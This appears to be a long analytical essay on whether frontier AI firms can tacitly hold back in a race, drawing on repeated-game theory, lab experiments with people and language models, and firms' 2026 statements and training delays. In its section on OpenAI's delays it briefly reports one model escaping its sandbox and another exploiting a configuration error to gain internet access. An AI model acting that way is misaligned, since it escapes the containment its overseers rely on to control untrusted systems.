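A bigger prize makes cheating more tempting without making the punishment harsher. Once all three firms are racing, each again has a one-in-three chance of winning, the same as under restraint, so rivals can take away the profits of a firm that cheats but not its equal chance at the prize. An ordinary cartel doesn't have this problem, because a bigger market increases both what a firm gains by cheating and what it loses when punished.

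A shorter race makes restraint harder to sustain in two ways, which is why the limit falls so fast. A firm that cheats is more likely to win the prize before the others respond, and the others have fewer rounds left to punish it.

The illustration also favors restraint by assuming that a cheat's advantage disappears after one round, whereas AI progress accumulates. If the cheat kept a 40% chance of winning for the rest of the race, the largest tolerable prize at *h* = 10% would fall from 705 to 188. Racing may also make the race end sooner. Suppose the race has a 5% chance of ending each round when everyone holds back and a 10% chance when everyone races. With a prize above about 600, the firms would earn more if all raced than if all held back, because they would reach the prize sooner, and the threat of a race would not deter any of them from cheating.

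### How restraint can survive a known end

Backward induction assumes each firm is certain that its rival will race in the last round. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that even a small doubt about what kind of player the rival is can sustain cooperation for most of a long game.

Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is committed, meaning that it will hold back until A races. Suppose also that A assumes the worst case, in which an uncommitted B races from the start, and that there is no discounting. If A holds back and B is uncommitted, A loses 24 in the first year. If B is committed, A gains 10 in every remaining year but the last. With at least 23 years to go, holding back has the higher expected payoff. An uncommitted B can work this out too, and does better by imitating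 a committed firm than by racing and revealing that it isn't committed. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length.

A reputation for restraint is therefore worth less in a short race. With six rounds left, the same calculation requires A to see at least a 32% chance that B is committed. The true requirement is lower, because an uncommitted B would have reason to pretend to be committed. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other prefers mutual cooperation, which is the preference of a firm in the 50% table. Public endorsements of a slower pace may help create that suspicion.

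*Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna, describes another way to avoid unravelling. Unravelling happens when the one-round game has only one equilibrium. If it has several, the firms can reward earlier restraint by playing a good one in the last round, or punish a lack of restraint by playing a bad one.

Their theorem concerns a repeated game that stays the same each round, but the idea also works when the danger grows. Suppose A and B play the 20% table this year and the 50% table next year, and both know that next year is the last. Next year, holding back together and racing together are both equilibria, worth 50 and 25 to each firm. The firms can therefore plan to hold back next year if both hold back this year, and to race otherwise. Under this plan, a firm that races this year gains 14 now but loses 25 next year, so it holds back if its discount factor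 is at least 0.56. The weakness, again, is that after a breach both firms might agree to drop the threat and hold back anyway.

### How close the end may be

No one knows which round of the AI race will be the last. The most likely candidate is the point at which AI takes over AI research, if that gives one firm a decisive lead. Gan's model covers the period from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The AI Futures Project has published forecasts of how long this period will last, and Gan reports medians of 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles, which the period has a 10% chance of exceeding, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

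Under either median, the incentives favour racing. If the race had the same chance of ending in each month it continued, the medians would imply a chance of about 21% or 11% that it ends within a given three-month round. In the illustration above, firms could then sustain restraint only if the prize were worth less than about 4 or 16 years, respectively, of the industry's profits under restraint. If rivals need four and a half months to notice a breach, as in the example in the last section, these limits fall to just under 2 years and about 10 years.

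The long tails of these forecasts favour restraint. If the race had a constant chance of ending each month, medians of 9 to 18 months would imply 90th percentiles of only 2.5 to 5 years, so the forecasters give much more weight to a long race than a constant chance would. A firm that takes these forecasts seriously can't treat any given quarter as the last, and if the race is still going after two years, the firm has reason to expect it to last several more years.

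In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum of automation in AI development. AI companies have for years used their models to make calculations on chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the far end of the spectrum, an AI would build its successor, which would build another, with no human involved or able to follow. Amodei writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future. He also proposes a waiting period before new models join in research, which would lengthen the race a little.

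Automating research may not be decisive. If several firms do it within months of each other and keep competing, there will be later rounds, and the figures above are too pessimistic. But as the example of A and B showed, firms may race now merely because they expect to race when research is automated.

### Losses, listings and patience

A firm can also run out of money before the race ends. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It is trying to raise $20 billion, enough to cover six months of its 2027 burn, and has had to give investors more time. It has also told them to expect revenue to triple in 2027, to about $105 billion, which would be harder to achieve if its models were delayed.

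The risk of running out of money pushes OpenAI towards racing, because a firm that may not be able to pay for the next round gives that round less weight, just as it would if the race were more likely to end. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, a 40% yearly chance of having to drop out would be enough to stop A or B from holding back.

Losses also give a firm a reason to welcome a joint slowdown. Much of the money goes on computing power that each company buys to keep up with the others, so if they all slowed down, they could all spend less. However, they could cut only spending they haven't already committed to, and these shared savings give OpenAI no reason to slow down alone.

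Anthropic is under less immediate pressure. In the latest quarter its operating loss was $567 million, against about $13.5 billion at OpenAI. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) treats its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 as a sign of how much it was spending, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's share price rose, and that its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, and it sold about 956 million of them, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). This money allows Anthropic to wait for a while, but it needs its revenue to keep growing because it has committed to buying around $800 billion of computing power by Mowshowitz's estimate, well above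 the minimum of $475 billion that Kahn reported.

A planned share listing offers a small prize on a fixed date. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to look like the leader on that date, and much less reason to care how its rivals respond afterwards. After the sale, the money raised makes it easier for the company to be patient. Twelve days after pricing its shares, Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pretraining, which fits this idea, though a single short delay is weak evidence for it.

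Public shareholders may then add a different pressure by judging the company every quarter. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release and asks whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares, so their patience may matter more than that of public shareholders. But he also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't pace itself unless the rest of the industry does too.

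Sam Altman gave this kind of pressure as a reason to stay private. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September he ruled out a 2026 listing as ill-advised while so much was happening in safety. He said that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest, and that it felt no pressure to list. But by December, two investors had told the *Financial Times* that unless sentiment about AI improved quickly, OpenAI might have to list for less than the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking privately, according to Dina. If OpenAI does need to list to pay its bills, it too will be racing for a prize with a set date.

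### If the danger also peaks near the end

The prize is closest at the end of the race, but the danger may be greatest then too. Suppose racing in the last round of the three-firm illustration could cause a disaster. If all three firms hold back, each can expect 3 + *V*/3. A firm that races alone can expect 5 + *V*/2 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. With no prize, it prefers to hold back if the chance of disaster is above 40%. With an enormous prize, that threshold falls to about 33%.

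As in *Racing to Ruin*, the size of the prize barely matters, because a disaster would destroy the prize too. How much the firm improves its chance of winning by racing alone matters much more. If racing alone gave the firm a 90% chance of winning an enormous prize, instead of 50%, the threshold would rise from 33% to 63%.

Above the threshold, the last round is a stag hunt, which the firms can use to support restraint in earlier rounds, as Benoit and Krishna describe. Rising danger can therefore prevent the usual unravelling, but only if all the leading firms believe in the danger and holding back reduces it.

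In Gan's model of three laboratories, holding back reduces the danger, but by less when the last stretch is short. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes the last three months of an 18-month transition. The table shows the results for shorter and longer transitions at full speed, with the reward for a head start and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed unchanged.

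| Length at full speed, months | Computing power that racing laboratories spend on research | Actual length, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 7 | 77% |
| 12 | 95% | 9 | 79% |
| 18 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 24 | 37% | 26 | 70% |
| 36 | 33% | 39 | 66% |

Laboratories race harder when the transition is short because delay then does less to reduce the danger. An extra month lets safety research advance, but it also exposes the laboratories to their existing models for a month longer. When they spend half their computing power on research, the gain in knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 11 points in both an 18-month and a 9-month transition. The extra exposure adds 2.6 points in the longer transition and 6.4 in the shorter one, because the same total danger falls in half the time. Gan finds that if safety research taught them nothing, even laboratories under a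 common rule would hurry.

Much of this depends on whether finishing the race ends the danger. Gan assumes that it does, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. An executive who believes this has a reason to get through the dangerous period quickly. The race in Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish, and a firm above the safety threshold becomes safe only when safety research catches up, so an executive who sees AI that way has a reason to wait.

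In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patient companies have more reason to pace themselves because the danger grows later in a race. A company worried about paying its bills over the next two quarters will give that later danger little weight, even if its leaders believe it is real.

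## What experiments with people and AI models show

Both human behavior and profitability affect whether executives would discount a distant danger or retaliate when a rival speeds up. Economists study this by having volunteers run imaginary firms and paying them according to the profits they make. In a laboratory, economists can change the number of firms or the chance that the game continues while keeping everything else the same.

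### Two sellers against four

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviewed earlier experiments in which firms choose quantities, and reported new ones with two to five firms under the same rules. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three produced about as much as they would in a one-round equilibrium. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

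Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested the price-setting game, in which restraint requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n*. Their 168 students ran firms with no production costs, selling to 300 customers who would each pay up to 100. The firm with the lowest price got all the customers. Each group played together for at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another. In most groups, participants set prices without communicating for the first half of the session. In the second half, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round.

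| Number of firms | Average price in silence | Average price with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

A five-in-six chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.83. Four firms need a factor of only 0.75 to keep prices high, yet without messages they charged 6. With messages they charged 81, although the messages changed neither the payoffs nor the chance of another round. So the groups of four without messages seem to have had enough to gain from high prices but no way to settle on a plan. Eight firms need a factor of 0.875, so high prices weren't an equilibrium for them. With messages they still averaged 55, but their prices fell as the rounds went on.

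Talking helped groups of four the most, and its effect lasted after the talking stopped. In six more four-firm markets, Fonseca and Normann let participants talk only in the first half of the session. Prices in the second half averaged 67, compared with 6 in markets where participants had not yet talked. Results varied a lot between the six markets. Prices were also drifting down, so the effect might have faded in a longer session.

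Groups also found it hard to restore high prices after coordination failed. Even when firms could exchange messages, once the lowest price had fallen below 99, the chance that everyone would charge 100 in the next round was 19% in groups of two firms and 1% in groups of eight.

Andres found in a later experiment that messages between people raise prices only if they are very explicit about how the cartel plans to behave. By that standard, expressing a general wish for slower AI development probably does little, while a specific message such as "each of us will start its next training run six weeks late" might do more.

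Experiments have repeatedly found that two firms collude more easily than four. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, found that pairs colluded tacitly more easily than groups of four or six when firms set quantities. Even in markets that Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran for 1,200 rounds, no group of four colluded permanently, although pairs gradually learned to collude. The evidence from people with business experience is more limited. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a 2014 experiment by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among the managers who took part.

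If the four large American laboratories behaved like these groups, they would be unlikely to slow down together in silence, however patient they were.

### Patience makes cooperation possible, but trust decides it

The prisoner's dilemma allows a closer test because it has only two players and two choices. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. After each round, the game continued or ended at random. Participants played several of these games in a row, and the table shows how many cooperated in the first round.

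| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is also risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Cooperation is risk dominant if it gives a higher expected payoff than defection to a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until somebody defects. This is a stricter test than equilibrium because it also depends on how much a player loses by cooperating alone, which does not affect the critical discount factor.

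In the game between A and B with a 20% risk of disaster, holding back is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.58, but it is risk dominant only if the factor is at least 0.79. With a discount factor of 0.6, A should hold back only if it is at least 96% sure that B will too. With a factor of 0.9, A needs to be only 24% sure.

People cooperate far less when cooperation isn't an equilibrium, as the theory of repeated games predicts, but the theory is poor at predicting how much they cooperate when it is. Among the games in which cooperation was an equilibrium, the share of people who opened the seventh game by cooperating ranged from 0% to 87%. The share was very low in a game where a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times as much as two players gained by both cooperating instead of both defecting. A race in which a small lead decides who wins a huge prize has the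 same problem, because a firm that holds back alone loses so much.

People respond more to the chance of another round as they gain experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that increasing that chance from about 10% to 90% raises cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. Frontier firms will probably run this race only once, so the modest first-game effect may be the better guide, although their executives have competed in other markets.

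The survey gives some support for the idea that a known end undermines cooperation. In a 2005 experiment, Dal Bó found significantly more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of the same expected length with a fixed end. A later experiment with contributions to a common fund found no such difference on average. When people know which round is the last, they often cooperate much more in the first round than near the end, when cooperation usually collapses. This pattern seems to fit the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues better than complete unravelling from the first round.

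### Spending too much to win

In the raffle-like contest described earlier, two players competing for a prize of $8 should each spend $2 in equilibrium. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compared 30 experiments on contests of this kind. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72%. In some experiments, the average participant lost money.

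Sheremeta considers several explanations. One is that people make mistakes, and bigger budgets allow bigger mistakes. In a four-player contest with an equilibrium of 22.5, participants who had 60 to spend put in 29.3 on average, while those who had 40 put in 21.0. The participants with more money may also have been more willing to spend it. Another explanation is that people like winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it. Both explanations could apply to AI companies, which have raised enormous amounts of money and whose leaders may care about being first for its own sake.

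In one of these experiments, Lim and colleagues found that people spent 30% more than the equilibrium amount with two contestants, 61% more with four and 230% more with nine. Applying these rates to the equilibrium formula gives the actual amounts spent.

| Contestants | Equilibrium spending per person, share of prize | Actual spending per person | Actual total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
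| 4 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.93 |

Each person spent about as much against eight rivals as against one, though in theory they should have spent less than half as much. Total spending therefore grew almost in proportion to the number of people. If firms behaved this way, the argument that two giants would race harder than five ordinary firms would be much weaker. But this is a single experiment, and Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, lists the effect of group size among the predictions that generally hold even though people overspend, along with the tendency of weaker contestants to give up.

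For tacit restraint, it matters more whether people learn to spend less when they keep facing the same opponents, and Sheremeta notes that they may. Across the 30 experiments, overspending was somewhat lower when opponents stayed the same, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that contestants learn to keep effort down is therefore much weaker than the clear evidence that pairs of sellers learn to keep prices up without communicating.

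### Level rivals in patent-race experiments

A patent race has several stages, so experimenters can watch how effort changes with the gap between the players. As mentioned earlier, Kassab and Xie found that people try hardest when tied. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports an experiment with a series of prizes and no fixed end, in which investment was highest when the rivals were close. Both results agree with the theory. In most of the 2010 experiment's races, one player eventually took a lasting lead.

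Experiments give less support to the prediction that leaders work harder than followers. It failed in Daniel Zizzo's 2002 experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, which tested the model by Harris and Vickers. The idea that matters most for AI, that a race intensifies when the gap closes, therefore has reasonable support, but relying on the finer details of these models would be unwise.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

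In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han let players trade safety for speed, which none of these other experiments does. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies.

In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

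Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. It could happen only to a player who won or tied. Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose unsafe in every round faced the full risk, and one who did so in a third of the rounds faced a third of it.

The level of risk made little difference. From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no effect, but they added the 10% version later. How much risk people accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

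The way the prize is awarded may explain this. If a race lasts nine rounds and both you and your rival always play safe, you tie and earn 59 points. If you instead make a single unsafe choice, you finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize, at only a ninth of the maximum risk. Your expected earnings are then about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, and still 99 when it is 90%. One small risk is therefore almost equally tempting in both versions, although if both players always choose unsafe, each can expect 27 points in the 60% version and only 7 in the 90% version.

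In the 10% version, players who all chose unsafe could expect 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get if all chose safe. That version was not a dilemma for the players, so it isn't surprising that people chose unsafe more often.

The strongest predictor of a person's choice was the opponent's choice in the previous round. If the opponent had chosen unsafe, the person's odds of choosing unsafe roughly doubled. Tacit restraint depends on players responding to each other in this way, but the same response can also spread unsafe play from one player to the other. These results are correlations, and Domingos and Han turned to them after their planned hypotheses had failed.

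The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. Being ahead was associated with safer play only among people who had chosen safe in the previous round. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe again.

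### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table compares the share of unsafe choices made by people and by five of the language models, along with the prediction of a model by Domingos and Han in which strategies that earn more spread through a population.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
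|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor these models came close to the predicted collapse in unsafe play at the highest risk. Claude Opus 5, which Pham and colleagues tested separately, came closer, choosing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

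Having nearly the same average as people doesn't make GPT-5.4-nano a good stand-in for them. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while most models showed only a few. GPT-5-nano, for example, followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

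| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano played much less safely in these races than in the two-player game, where it chose unsafe about 55% of the time, but the two sets of races weren't matched. Adding companies also changes the payoffs. When everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 in a five-company race. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, the experiment can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

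A more basic problem with treating these results as evidence about strategy is that the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. That model is not among those in the tables, and larger ones may well do better.

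The models also responded strongly to wording. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let an AI model advise it on the race could therefore get opposite advice depending on how it described itself. This experiment is much weaker evidence of how the companies' human leaders would behave than the experiment with people is.

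### From the laboratory to frontier firms

The small stakes could bias these results in either direction. People playing for £2 may gamble for fun, while a board deciding on a training run worth billions has advisers and time to think. But larger sums also raise the reward for winning, and Sheremeta's comparison gives no reason to think bigger budgets make people more careful.

In one respect, the experiments probably make tacit restraint easier than it is for frontier AI firms. In Domingos and Han's race and in the pooled prisoner's dilemmas, players learned after every round exactly what their rival had done. The sellers in Fonseca and Normann's markets saw every price. Frontier firms often wait months for much vaguer evidence. Groups of four that can't hold back together with perfect information would be unlikely to do better without it.

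In another respect it may be too harsh. In Domingos and Han's race, the setback hits only the player who took the risk and won, so a rival's carelessness doesn't harm anyone else. None of the experiments described here includes the shared danger that can turn a race into a stag hunt, so they can't show whether that danger would make people hold back.

Like a stag hunt, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with sufficiently patient players has a good equilibrium and a bad one. In some of the games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, most people defected even when cooperation was risk dominant. Two firms could fail in the same way even if both feared a disaster and knew they would be better off pacing themselves.

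## What the leading firms said and did in 2026

In the experiments, groups of four rarely cooperated in holding back unless they could talk to each other. Four large laboratories lead American AI development, and their executives have often talked about slowing down, mostly in public. But a chief executive can endorse a slower pace without changing what the firm does. It therefore helps to separate statements from actions that required a firm to give something up, and to look at how its rivals responded.

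### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The clause let the company adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

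The clause resembles a trigger strategy. Rivals can read the condition in advance, and OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment, so they would know when it had responded. But the clause is a weak threat. OpenAI says only that it may respond, and it would do so only after a release, which can come months after a rival decides to skimp on safeguards. Looser safeguards at OpenAI also don't hurt that rival unless they help OpenAI win the rival's customers.

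A shop's promise to match any lower price is probably a closer comparison. Such promises can keep prices high, because competitors know that cutting their own prices won't win them many customers. Similarly, a laboratory considering skipping safeguards to reach the market first knows that OpenAI could skip some too. If it skips them anyway, safeguards could weaken at both companies.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

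The change may have been a step towards racing, but unconditional restraint is also a poor basis for tacit coordination. In the 20% table from the opening section, a firm whose rival always holds back earns 64 a year by racing and 50 by holding back too. It has a reason to hold back only if its rival's restraint depends on its own. Dropping an unconditional promise can therefore make mutual restraint easier, if the firm replaces it with a conditional one that rivals believe.

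One reader of StanislavKrym's post describes Anthropic's position as asking every frontier laboratory to slow down, itself included, while refusing to stop alone. To defend this position, the reader supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then double the risk from 20% to 40% by stopping alone. This explains the refusal, but a trigger strategy also requires Anthropic to state how far it would slow down if its rivals did.

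The one remaining promise that does not depend on what rivals do comes from Amodei, who writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This matches Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader that faces enough danger slows down even if its rival never will.

### Statements from July to September

By July, many people besides a few chief executives wanted a slower pace. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down, explaining that each is under intense competitive pressure not to do so unilaterally.

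They gave up little by signing, but it may have changed what the firms believe about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. Game theorists use this term for something that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on. In the 50% table, A should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that B will. A's confidence should rise when it learns that B's chief scientist is worried, and rise again when it learns that B knows A is worried too.

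The chief executives followed on 12 September. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk also had a commercial reason to agree, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers.

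These endorsements committed the firms to very little. Anthropic committed itself to one measure, giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei proposed limits on speed that companies in democratic countries would have to set together. None of the four named a date, a training run or a number. In the price-setting experiments, messages worked when they were explicit about what each firm would do, and these endorsements were not that explicit.

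Another reason to discount such statements comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who pointed out in 1990 that even in a stag hunt, a player may want its rival to hold back whether or not it plans to do so itself. In the 50% table, B's restraint raises A's payoff from 10 to 50 if A holds back, and from 25 to 40 if A races. A firm that intended to race would therefore endorse a general slowdown as readily as one that intended to hold back.

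David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a cruder version of this argument the same night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Altman seemed to accept part of the challenge. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. But addressing safety is a broader aim than slowing down, and a firm can do much of it without falling behind its rivals.

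### What OpenAI delayed

OpenAI had already slowed down when Amodei's essay appeared. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. A sandbox is a closed environment where developers run a model they don't yet trust.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models a second time in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had resumed by 24 October, after overhauling its security, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted less than eight weeks.

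Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an improvement.

OpenAI gave up much more through these acts than through Altman's endorsement. But each act followed a problem with one of its own models, and OpenAI resumed training after overhauling its security. It did not tie any of these decisions to what Anthropic or Google was doing. Tacit coordination requires that link, because without it a firm has no reason to expect its rivals to match its restraint.

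Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. The autumn's releases don't prove that the September statements were empty, because the models that came out in November mostly reflect decisions made before the essay. If training takes three months and internal use another six weeks, as in the earlier example, a firm that changed its plans on 12 September would not release the first affected model until late January 2027.

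### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary, and also lists pauses in model launches among Anthropic's voluntary measures.

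As a second, experimental measure, when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic's transfer of staff may be better evidence than the dates. Rojas reports that the more than 100 technical employees it moved came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that advance the frontier. A transfer of that size would be hard to invent because the employees would know, whereas a company could easily describe an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly expects that somebody would blow the whistle if the delay itself were a cover for racing.

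OpenAI responded within hours with another essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This proposal is more specific than "I agree with Dario", but it concerns how capable AI should become, whereas Anthropic's delay concerns the pace of development. It also did not change OpenAI's own training schedule.

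OpenAI could reply that it had already lost time to a delay of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions OpenAI's September delay alongside Anthropic's and notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. The reader who defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone thinks the two slowdowns were about equally long. If so, OpenAI lost several weeks in the autumn, Anthropic is losing about as many in the winter, and neither has gained much on the other.

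That pattern is the closest thing in the record to reciprocity. Firms that wanted to slow down without changing their relative positions could do it by taking turns. But Amodei didn't present the delay as a response to OpenAI's pause, which began with an accident.

No matching delay by Google, SpaceXAI or Meta was publicly known by early December. Five days is too short for a large company to rearrange its training schedule, so this is weak evidence of how they will respond. For now, the two firms with known delays are also the top two on the capability index, and Hassabis and Musk have supported pacing only in words.

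The firms have also been discussing explicit arrangements. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree. If one of these proposals succeeds, the firms will be slowing down by explicit agreement rather than tacit coordination.

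### How much time the delay buys

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Six weeks sounds like a lot because, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The gap between six weeks and three days exists because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run should start from a better recipe in January than it would have in November. Anthropic can also use the computing power set aside for the run for other work.

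The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model than a delayed run, because the wait slows the feedback from each new AI model to the next, while a run is delayed only once. By Lifland's figures, if developers kept up the wait while AI took over more of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment, not the continuing practice that these figures assume.

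The number of days of delay also doesn't fully measure what Anthropic is trying to do. If it makes its weights harder to steal, that helps even if the next model arrives on nearly the same date. Better security would also slow the copying that lets Chinese developers keep up, so American firms could later slow down for longer without falling behind.

Mowshowitz weighs this against the speed that Anthropic adds for the rest of the year. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety pushes its rivals to copy both the racing and the safety efforts. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

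### One firm's restraint against a common rule

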